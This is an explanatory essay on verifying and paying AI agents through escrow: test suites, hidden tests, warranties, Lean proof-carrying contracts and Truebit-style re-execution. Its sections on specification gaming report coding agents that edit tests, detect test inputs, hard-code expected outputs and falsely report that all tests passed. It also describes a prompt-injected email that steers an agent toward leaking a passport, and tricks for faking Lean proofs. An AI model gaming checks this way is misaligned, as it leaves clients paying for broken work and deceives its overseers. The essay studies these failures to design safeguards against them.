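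Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for the verifiable part of a job can also make the rest worse. Suppose the agent's owner cares only about the total computing time the agent uses, not how that time is divided. The owner earns *a* for each hour spent on passing tests and *b* for each hour spent on qualities that no test measures, such as readable code. The agent will spend time on both only if *a* = *b*. If nothing can measure readability, *b* is zero, and the agent will spend every hour on the tests for any positive *a*. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, for example for a teacher who should encourage curiosity as well as raise test scores. But a fixed wage requires someone who will do a reasonable job without a bonus, and an anonymous provider guaranteed $1,500 could deliver nothing.

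AI developers face a similar problem when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a misspecified reward, which fails to capture what people value, to an incomplete contract, which fails to capture what the parties intended. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates this comparison. Contracts between people work despite being incomplete because courts, customs and shared norms help fill the gaps. A human contractor would know not to put card numbers in a log file even if the contract didn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use this outside structure to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

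Developers train coding agents largely by rewarding code that passes a test suite, and a client with a test-based escrow then pays them for the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, and that using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason substantially increased how often it did this.

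### Agents that pass without doing the task

When an agent's code passes its tests, it is hard to tell whether the agent cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this by using tests that no honest solution can pass. They altered the tests for 349 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified to contradict the task, as if a test for a prime-number function required it to reject 7. The agents were told to follow the task description and report faulty tests, so every pass was a case of cheating.

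GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

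Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the same idea with newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they were also told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

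| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Of these, attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | None to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In one task, Gemini wrote a correct search program, added a line that returned the wrong answer for the exact list in the faulty test, and accurately reported that all tests had passed. The two Claude models left the faulty test failing and told the user about it in 238 of 240 attempts.

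An escrow that required all five tests to pass would have paid Gemini every time and never paid Claude. If faulty tests are common, such an escrow drives away the providers that a client should want. The escrow could instead pay part of the fee to an agent that stops and demonstrates a fault in the tests. Zhong and colleagues tried a similar option, without payment, by letting agents flag a task for human attention and end the attempt. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. If an escrow paid for such reports, someone would have to check each alleged fault, or agents would collect the partial fee by complaining about sound tests.

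The wording of the job can greatly affect how often agents cheat. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification overrode any test that contradicted it, and an assurance that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating stopped, with no cases in 280 attempts. A warning that a human auditor would review every change was less dependable. It cut Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen.

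In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents working alone on a task with a faulty test broke the rules 7% of the time. When their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A client that tells its provider that escrow will release payment when the tests pass gives it much the same information.

Claude's zero may partly reflect the tasks, which were about as simple as checking for a palindrome. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on 37.5% of the company's own impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. OpenAI's models have also changed since GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when a task was difficult or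 impossible, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But staying within an authorised target isn't the same as refusing to game a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Hidden tests

On larger jobs, code can pass the tests an agent can see and still fail in use, even when the agent didn't intend to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, all of which the specification required. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each command worked alone but couldn't pass information to the others. In the worst tenth of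 runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Deliberate cheating was rare in these tasks, but one case was extreme. An agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run picked the table because of its higher visible score, and an escrow that compared visible scores would have done the same.

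*Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any cheating. The distinction hardly matters for the escrow, since the client has paid for a broken database either way. It matters more when deciding whether to lower the provider's reputation score or take its collateral, because the parties may want to reserve those penalties for dishonesty.

Hidden tests would therefore have stopped the worst of these payments. Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it made the agents worse at ordinary, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved their performance, though they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test.

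A client could combine the two approaches by showing the agent some tests and hiding others. Showing the agent harder tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Hidden tests also give the client a way to cheat. Acme could hide a test that no program can pass, refuse payment and keep the code. Acme could publish a hash of the hidden tests before the work starts and reveal the tests afterwards. This would prove that the tests hadn't changed, but not that they were fair. SpecBench demonstrates fairness with a reference program that passes every test, but a client that already had such a program wouldn't need to hire anyone.

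The tests also have to stay hidden. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard tasks, nearly every model tested searched for the answer in places it wasn't meant to look, so a test stored on the same machine as the agent is poorly hidden. Hidden tests also lose their value with use, because a provider that may resubmit learns something from every rejection, and a test revealed to settle one dispute is public for the next job. Even a large hidden suite checks only a sample of inputs, whereas criteria written as theorems can cover all of them.

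### Tests from a third party

An outside tester could solve some of these problems. Acme and the agent would agree on the specification, and the tester would write the hidden tests from it, with no reason to make them impossible to pass. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a setup that would suit this. The agent can see one scoring program while it works, and a separate evaluator in an isolated environment recalculates the result from data the agent can't reach.

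This keeps the agent away from the tests, but the tester still knows them. The tester could sell them to the provider for a share of the $1,500, and the client would see a pass from a genuine test run. The stake needed to deter such a sale follows the same formula as for a corrupt evaluator, but the chance of detection may be lower because nobody has to falsify a verdict. Splitting the suite among several testers would make it harder to buy, but each of them would have to be paid to understand the job.

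An honest tester can't test for what Acme forgot to specify, either. A good one would add tests for common faults in payment software, such as card numbers in log files, but the provider could fairly object to requirements it never agreed to. The contract would have to permit such additions in general terms, and someone would have to decide what those terms cover. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a test suite written by neither the agent nor the reviewers.

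Some jobs don't need outside checks. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that their protocol adds little when the client can cheaply run its own tests.

### Staged payments

Paying in stages limits how much the client can lose before it discovers a problem. It doesn't suit a single bug fix, but a client that orders a whole database could pay separately for storage, search and reporting. Each stage would involve less code, which should help if the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grows with the amount of code.

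A provider may stop partway through if the remaining work would cost more than it pays. Suppose a $1,500 job has three stages that pay $500 each and cost the provider $100, $100 and $700 in computing. The provider earns $600 if it finishes the job but $800 if it leaves after the second stage. To keep it working, the client has to pay at least $700 for the last stage, so nearly half the fee depends on the final test. That might leave $400 for each of the first two stages.

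That final test has to cover the finished product. If the client pays at each stage for one feature that works alone, the provider has an incentive to build the kind of database that failed in SpecBench, with parts that don't work together. And if the storage turns out at the reporting stage to be badly designed, the client has already paid for it.

### A warranty period

The client could also hold money back until the software has been in use for a while. This can let an outsider verify what only the parties could observe before. It may be impossible to prove on the day of delivery that a fix is unsound, but if a customer is charged twice three weeks later, the payment records will show it.

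A warranty deters a fake fix if

*d* × *H* ≥ *s*,

where *d* is the chance that the fault appears during the warranty, *H* is the money the provider would lose, and *s* is what it saves by faking the work. Suppose a fake saves Acme's agent $200 and puts its $500 collateral at risk. The chance of exposure must then be at least 40%. If there is a 10% chance that the fault appears within the 24 hours for which RAILS holds the collateral, the expected penalty is only $50. If the chance rises to 60% over 30 days, the expected penalty is $300 and faking no longer pays.

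The longer wait is expensive for honest providers. An agent that does one such job a day has $500 locked up under a one-day warranty and $15,000 under a 30-day one. A new provider may not have that much, and an established one will add the cost to its price. A provider that expects to abandon its blockchain address can lose only the money already held, so a promise to repair faults for free is worth little unless collateral backs it.

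A warranty also doesn't cover faults that never cause a recordable event, such as tangled code, which can cost Acme more than the original bug without causing a double charge. When a double charge does occur, the cause may be the agent's fix, a change that Acme's engineers made last week, or a test payment that Acme sent on purpose to get its money back. The payment records can't show which of these was the cause, so a contested claim again needs a judge.

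## A travel contract settled by a formal proof

An escrow can also pay on a mathematical proof instead of acceptance tests. Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi proposed such an escrow in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), where a program called the Airlock holds the money. The provider's agent must prove before each action that it will respect the contract, and must prove before it gets paid that the job is finished.

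The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The proofs here are in Lean, a formal language whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step.

### The clauses and the goal

In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of €300 in escrow, along with the family's passport file. The travel budget of €2,000 is separate. The contract has clauses, which must hold at every moment, and a goal, which triggers the payment. If *x* stands for the records of the task, the clauses are

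*B*(*x*) ⇔ *x*.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ *x*.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ *x*.booked: *x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7.

In words, the agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, it may disclose the passport only to the consulate, and every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each booking (*h*, *n*, *m*) consists of a hotel, a night and an amount. The goal is

*Goal*(*x*) ⇔ (∀*n* ∈ {1, 2, 3} ∃*h*, *m*: (*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ *x*.booked) ∧ *x*.visa = granted.

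This means that each of the three nights is booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses it, or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, also a sealed environment. The agent can affect the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the payment. The Airlock doesn't run on a blockchain, but it can pay through one.

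### From a tool call to the payment

The agent first tries to book a night at Hotel Belvedere for €260, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. It has to send a proof with the request. The Airlock writes the statement to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. It uses the clauses *C*, the agent's view *v* of the records, and a model *D* of what the tool can do. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that a call with input *i*, starting from state *s*, may pass through or end in state *s′*. The agent must prove that

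for every *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*): (∃*s′*: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*)) ∧ (∀*s′*: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⇒ *C*(*s′*)).

The first bracket requires the model to describe the call. Without this requirement, a call that the model doesn't describe would have no outcomes and would pass automatically. The second bracket requires every possible outcome to satisfy the clauses, whatever the hidden parts of the records contain.

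Belvedere has no rating yet, so booking it could break the rating clause. The statement is therefore false and has no valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't make the booking. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the same 5 from its records.

Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent asks to book the first night there for €900. The call can leave the total commitment at zero or raise it to €900, and both are within the budget. Lean's automation can prove this, and the Airlock makes the booking. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have blocked this booking even if the other two nights cost only €500 each, for a total of €1,900.

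Next, the agent downloads its mail. One message, supposedly from the visa office, contains an instruction to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply. Because the address isn't on the approved list, the proof fails and the passport isn't sent, even if the Airlock doesn't recognise the message as an attack.

Once the hotels are booked, the agent claims its fee. The visa is still pending, so the goal is false and the Airlock rejects the claim. The agent then sends the passport to the consulate, which grants the visa. The agent's second claim includes a valid proof of the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency €300. The payment doesn't need the family's approval, so the family can't use the trip and then refuse to pay. Under ERC-8183, a client that is its own evaluator can do this.

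Conditions keep changing while the agent writes its proofs. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control step, which rereads the records and ends the contract if the consulate has refused the visa or the deadline is close. Each request includes the maximum number of control steps it may wait, and its proof must cover any change the models allow in that time.

Every statement in this example is a sum, a lookup or a comparison, so an ordinary program could check it without any proof from the agent. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use this simpler approach in *LEANGUARD*. Their guard evaluates rules written in Lean on each tool call, and they proved once that the evaluation matches the rules' formal meaning. Separate proofs are needed when no program can decide a condition in general, such as whether a delivered program is correct for every possible input.

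### What the theorems guarantee

Under the commitment theorem, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, each control step preserves them, and each tool call runs only with a proof that it preserves them too.

By the completion theorem, a contract ends in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting don't hold, settled if the payment procedure ran from a state in which the goal held, and terminated if a control step found a reason to stop and ran the refund. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

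The theorems make no assumption about the agent's honesty or competence, but they rest on seven others.

| Assumption | What it requires for the trip |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Complete tool models | The tools cause no change in the records that their models leave out |
| Safe control | The Airlock can start, wait and refund without breaking a clause |
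| Correct execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked |
| Faithful records | A recorded booking matches a real one |
| Adequate clauses | Records that meet the clauses and goal imply the real protection and the real bookings that the parties specified |
| Isolation | The agent has no other way to spend money or send the passport |

The first four are enough for guarantees about the Airlock's records. The other three extend these guarantees to the outside world and to any agent.

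The agency gets less protection than the family. The family can't veto a proved claim, but nothing guarantees that the agent will find a proof in time or that the payment service will complete the transfer. An agent that has done all the work but can't prove it within 30 days loses the €300. That is unlikely with a goal this simple but could easily happen with a harder one.

### The hotel rating

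No formula can judge the hotels, so the contract appoints an expert to do it. Here the expert is a language model with a fixed prompt, which rates the hotels from their photos and reviews. The parties agree to treat its recorded answer as true. When the agent proves that Aurora has a rating of at least 7, it proves only that the model gave Aurora such a rating.

Recording the first answer matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If a poor hotel had a 10% chance of getting a 7 on each attempt, an agent that could ask 20 times would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one 7. But under this rule, a good hotel that unluckily gets a 6 on its only attempt stays off the list unless the contract allows new evidence.

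New evidence is also the easiest way around the rule. Belvedere controls its own photos and descriptions, and it wants the booking as much as the agency wants the commission. Both parties know the model and the prompt, so the agency can test different versions of the listing on a copy of the model until one gets a 7, for perhaps a few cents per attempt. The Airlock can limit how often the agent asks for a rating, but it can't detect tests run on the copy.

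Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. They suggest testing the expert on borderline and adversarial examples, specifying which evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts, but they don't evaluate any of these measures.

Even with a perfect expert, the rating clause would only set a minimum. If Belvedere deserved a 7, the agency could book it for the commission and ignore a better and cheaper hotel next door.

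### Records and the world

A proof about the budget concerns the Airlock's ledger, but the family cares about what the payment company charges. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* connects the two in detail. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it reserves the full amount in its ledger. For each instruction *j*, this should ensure that

*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is the amount charged, *u*ⱼ the spending limit sent to the payment company, and *r*ⱼ the amount reserved. Adding up all the instructions shows that the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, which the clauses keep below €2,000.

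The second inequality depends on the Airlock's own code, which its developers can verify. The first depends on the payment company never charging more than the limit. If the company is allowed to exceed limits by 2%, the Airlock has to reserve €918 for a €900 room. If the company breaks its own rules, the proof remains valid but the family loses money.

Hotel bookings are harder to verify. The Airlock can confirm who sent a booking confirmation, but not whether the hotel is actually holding a room. The goal covers this only if the hotel honours its confirmations. The oracle problem therefore remains, even though the system doesn't need a blockchain.

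Another gap is that the agency gets its fee once the bookings and the visa are in place, before the family has slept in any of the hotels. The completion theorem covers the moment payment begins. A hotel working with the agency could send real confirmations for all three nights and cancel them the next day, and the agency would keep its €300. To prevent this, the contract could hold back part of the fee until after the trip, but then someone would have to report whether the trip went well.

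Ciliberto and colleagues propose listing every condition that the proof relies on and recording how the parties deal with each one, but they don't claim to remove these dependencies. A condition may have its own proof, a named party may take responsibility for it, tests or monitoring may reduce the risk, or the parties may accept the risk. Deposits or insurance could pay for failures, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave the design of such remedies to later work.

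### Trusting the Airlock

With the Airlock, the family and the agency have to trust its software instead of each other. The code is open, and the parties use remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to check which version is running. Anyone may host it. An attacker who took control of a running Airlock could pay out the escrow, spend the budget and copy the passport. One family's €300 fee may not justify the effort, but a host with 10,000 such contracts would hold €3 million in fees alone.

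The proof checker must also check the right statement. Lean lets users define new notation, so an agent could redefine the symbols in the Airlock's statement to mean "true" and then submit a valid proof of that. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, agents have exploited notation changes in another Lean submission system. The paper proposes building the statement directly in the kernel's language, which submitted notation can't alter.

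*AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, warns that a file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. The service's verification tool therefore rejects files that use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, add new axioms, or prove a different or weaker statement. For speed, the tool doesn't recheck everything, so a file that inserts unchecked results directly into Lean's environment could still pass. An escrow should use one of the stricter checkers available. It could also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that an attacker would have to find a flaw in all of them.

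### What the contract leaves out

A flawless Airlock would still enforce a badly written contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

The travel contract has similar gaps. Its goal requires only a hotel for each of three nights, so hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. The contract also lets the agent book the rooms before the consulate has decided on the visa. If the consulate refuses, the family gets its €300 fee back but may have €1,900 of bookings it can't use. A clause allowing only refundable bookings until the visa arrives would fix this, but the parties have to foresee the problem to include one. As with Acme's software contract, they can't foresee everything, so some gaps will remain.

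Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using formalizer agents, which would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for unwanted outcomes that satisfy them. Before the family signs, a good formalizer might show them that a trip with hotels in three countries would meet the terms. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest reviewed templates for common purchases, but they don't develop or test either idea. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), drawing on their work at a software verification firm, describe a similar problem in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that now that AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

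LEANGUARD gives a rough idea of how much a formal translation can miss. Sankar and colleagues translated simulated customer-service policies for a shop, an airline and a telecom company into 45 Lean rules. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules covered only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Without the guard, agents running on five language models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls. With it, they still attempted forbidden calls, but the guard blocked every one before it ran.

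A language-model judge then compared the agents' actions with the original written policies. It flagged violations in 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 5.6% of the guarded ones. Some of these violations may not be real, because the judge was one of the five models and could overlook evidence that the guard had checked. Still, the result suggests that the formal rules did not cover a large part of what the written policies required.

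### What exists and which jobs it suits

Ciliberto and colleagues have published Lean versions of their definitions and proofs, and an implementation of the Airlock. The travel session is an illustration, and its proof scripts are only schematic. They report no trials with real bookings or payments and no figures on how often agents find the required proofs in time. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract, and they plan to cover subcontracting in a second paper.

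Proofs for simple purchases are probably not an obstacle. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean look for small corrections to tool calls that their guard had blocked because of a wrong value. For 88 of 252 such calls, Lean found a correction and proved that the rules allowed it, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They ran this search on recorded calls, not during live conversations.

Formal goals best suit jobs whose result is a formal object. A client that wants a proof of a particular theorem can state the theorem as the goal and needs no expert or outside records. Software is the next best fit, if someone can specify what it should do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked against specifications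 that people had approved.

The job did not use escrow, but an escrow could have released payment when the kernel accepted the proof. The client could have skipped the 6.5 million lines, but would have had to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. That is still a lot for an ordinary client to review, though the processor description can be reused for other jobs.

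A more modest version may suit everyday software. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, has a team approve a plan before a coding agent starts work. The agent must then prove that its code meets the plan, and test the parts where no proof is possible. Under such a plan, Acme could require a proof that two identical payment notices within five seconds never cause more than one charge. The proof would cover every such pair, so the agent would have no test cases to recognise. Whether Acme's engineers can easily maintain the code would still be a matter of opinion.

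Payments, bookings and document deliveries are also reasonable candidates because companies already record them in standard forms. The goal can be precise, but checking whether it was met depends on companies supplying accurate records.

The $1,000 heat-pump report is poorly suited to formal proof. A formal goal could require the report's totals to match the data and each figure to have a source. To judge the quality of the analysis, the parties would have to appoint an expert and set a minimum score. The provider could then prove that the expert gave the report an 8, but the proof would add nothing to the expert's opinion.

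## Re-running the work with money at stake, from Truebit to language models

If a job is to run a program, anyone who has the program and its inputs can check the result by running it again. A smart contract can't re-run a long computation, because every node on the blockchain would have to repeat it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) compared the whole Ethereum network's computing capacity to a typical smartphone's in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. Their system, Truebit, therefore accepts a result unless someone objects, a design that developers call optimistic.

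The provider posts its result together with a bond. During a challenge period, anyone may re-run the program, and a checker that gets a different result can post its own bond and dispute the provider's. If nobody disputes it, the contract pays the provider. A comment in the forum thread *EVM optimistic rollup using Truebit* gives one week as the typical challenge period for such protocols. A longer period ties up more of an honest provider's money.

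### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the provider and a challenger disagree about the result of a program with a billion steps. They agree on what the computer's memory contained at the start but not at the end, so there must be a first step at which their records differ, and the contract requires them to find it.

The provider states what the memory contained after 500 million steps. If the challenger agrees, the disputed step is in the second half of the program; if not, it is in the first. The provider then states what the memory contained in the middle of that half, and the search continues. After every round, the two sides agree about the memory at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about it at the end. A cheating provider can lie about a midpoint, but that only moves the dispute to another false step.

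Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so *n* rounds can search a program of 2ⁿ steps. A program of a billion steps needs 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, and one a thousand times longer needs 40.

The memory is too large to post on a blockchain, so the provider posts a single hash of it, the root of a Merkle tree. The provider builds the tree by hashing each piece of the memory, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Anyone can then check a single piece against the root using a short chain of hashes. At the end of the search, the provider reveals only the pieces that the disputed step uses, and the contract carries out that step. Whoever was wrong loses their bond, as does anyone who misses a deadline.

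Because the blockchain decides the last step, one honest challenger can defeat a false result no matter how many others support it. That isn't true of optimistic systems that settle disputes by a vote, such as UMA's oracle.

Thirty rounds with a message from each side take about 60 transactions. At the prices AgentBond's developer estimated, they would cost roughly $100 to $300 on Ethereum's main network, too much for a $10 job, but less than $1 on a cheaper network. The provider can also shorten the search by posting more states in each round. With 32 states per round, searching a billion steps takes six rounds.

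### The verifier's dilemma

All this depends on somebody checking the result. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) explained why that may not happen among miners, the computers that competed to add new blocks of transactions to Bitcoin and, at the time, Ethereum. A miner earned money by adding the next block first, so it lost time whenever it verified somebody else's. Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners had good reason to accept blocks unchecked. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015.

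Checkers of an escrowed job are in a similar position. Suppose a job pays $10. Doing it honestly costs the provider $6 in computing, faking it costs $0.10, and the bond is $50. An honest provider earns $4. A cheat earns $9.90 if nobody checks, and loses $50.10 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of a check, cheating doesn't pay when

9.90 × (1 − *p*) − 50.10 × *p* ≤ 4, or *p* ≥ 5.90 / 60 ≈ 9.8%.

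Checking about one job in ten is therefore enough to deter fraud. But a checker has to spend $6 to re-run the job, and it earns something only if it finds a fraud. Truebit gives successful challengers at most half of the cheat's bond, which is $25 here. If *f* is the share of jobs that are fraudulent, checking pays only when

25 × *f* ≥ 6, or *f* ≥ 24%.

If fraud falls below 24%, checkers lose money and stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Fraud and checking balance when 24% of jobs are fraudulent and checkers examine 9.8% of all jobs. The escrow then pays for fraudulent work in about 22% of jobs.

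Raising the bond to $500 and the reward to $250 lowers the equilibrium fraud rate to 2.4%, but providers have to lock up ten times as much money. No bond can bring the rate to zero, because nobody would be paid for checking if every provider were honest. Giving the checker the whole $50 bond would halve the fraud rate from 24% to 12%, but a cheating provider that expected a challenge could then challenge itself from a second address and get its bond back.

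A client can avoid the dilemma by re-running a random tenth of its jobs and treating the cost, about $0.60 per job, as part of the price. This works if providers believe the client will keep checking even when it finds no fraud. But many clients hire a provider because they lack the hardware to do the work. Anyone else who later relies on the result also has to take the client's word that it checked.

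### Forced errors

Truebit requires providers to submit wrong results for some jobs, so that checkers always have something to find. The provider first commits to the hashes of a correct result and an incorrect one, before it knows which it must submit. The hash of the next block on the blockchain, combined with a random number the provider committed to in advance, then determines the choice. Checkers don't learn about a forced error until they have decided whether to challenge. A checker that catches one wins a jackpot, and the provider must reveal the correct result, so the client still gets what it ordered.

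Suppose 1% of the $10 jobs contain a forced error. To cover the $6 cost of a check, the prize has to be at least $6 / 0.01 = $600. Checking then pays for itself even if no provider cheats. Truebit planned only one forced error per thousand jobs, which would require a $6,000 prize.

Clients pay for these prizes. If one checker examines every job, the prizes average $6 per job, as much as the work itself costs. Teutsch and Reitwießner wanted several checkers per job and estimated a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, which here would be $30 to $300. They calculated that an attacker holding up to a sixth of all checkers' deposits would then have less than a 1% chance of getting a false result past the other checkers.

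A checker could pretend to be ten people to collect ten shares of a jackpot, so Truebit halves the total payout for each additional challenger. If two checkers find the same forced error, they share $300 instead of $600. But an attacker can then shrink the jackpot to almost nothing by challenging a forced error a hundred times. If the attacker does this often enough, honest checkers may leave, and the attacker can submit a false result that nobody examines. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers pick their jobs at random and ignore occasional lost jackpots.

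A provider could also publish its random number early to prove that its job has no forced error, so that nobody would bother to check it. Under a later patch, if someone reports the leak, Truebit cancels the result, destroys half of the provider's bond and gives the other half to whoever reported it.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the jackpots. Several providers would do each job, and each would have to prove that it hadn't copied the answer by mixing a secret into its records of the computation and revealing a randomly chosen piece. Checkers would earn a steadier income, but the client would pay for the same work several times.

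No version of the scheme can account for how much someone could gain outside it from a false result. If a $10 computation decides who receives $100,000, a $50 bond is no deterrent. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge this and suggest that people with a lot at stake will check the result themselves.

### Where Truebit stands now

The company now steers users away from this open contest. Its page *Don't just trust, verify*, which predates a theft in January 2026, said the Ethereum version was still available but encouraged everyone to move to a newer service, Truebit Verify.

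According to Truebit's documentation, the new service's central hub, run by the company, sends each task to several randomly selected nodes. They return encrypted answers so that none can copy another's. If the answers match, Truebit says, the client gets the result "in less than a second". If they don't, a Truebit Control Node re-runs the task and "acts as a judge". The client no longer waits a week or depends on a stranger hoping for a jackpot, but it has to trust the company's judge. And if one cheat owns all the selected nodes (the documentation's sample task has just two), their answers will match and no dispute will arise.

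In January 2026, attackers stole 8,535 ether, worth $26.6 million, through a Truebit contract that was about five years old. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, a number in the contract grew too large for the space reserved for it, which let the attackers create Truebit's TRU tokens for nothing and exchange them for ether. The theft did not involve the verification game, but it matters for staking because Truebit's nodes post their stakes in TRU. The token fell by 99.9%, as The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reported, so a stake worth $5,000 before the theft would have been worth about $5 afterwards.

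### Why two honest runs can differ

Staked re-execution relies on two honest computers getting the same answer. With language models they often don't, even when they use the same model and prompt.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4, for a total of 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Graphics chips, which run most language models, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different chips split them differently, and the same chip may split them differently when it handles other customers' requests in the same batch.

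When two candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one a language model picks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the text may then differ too. Models also choose among likely tokens at random, but this is easier to reproduce because the parties can agree on a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

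For an escrow, this means that an honest provider could lose its bond because a checker used a different chip.

### Making every run identical

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the differences between chips' results by fixing the order of the additions. Its software library, RepOps, developed at Gensyn, lets a chip calculate different entries of a matrix in parallel but makes it add up the numbers within each entry in a set order. Any chip that follows the same rounding standard then gets exactly the same result. The computation is slower because the chip can't use all of its parallel capacity.

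| Model | Graphics chip | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

These figures probably understate the overhead for a commercial service. The baseline is ordinary software that uses 32-bit numbers, but many services use shorter numbers to save memory and time. RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers in these tests and guaranteed identical results only for models that fit on a single chip, which excludes the largest ones.

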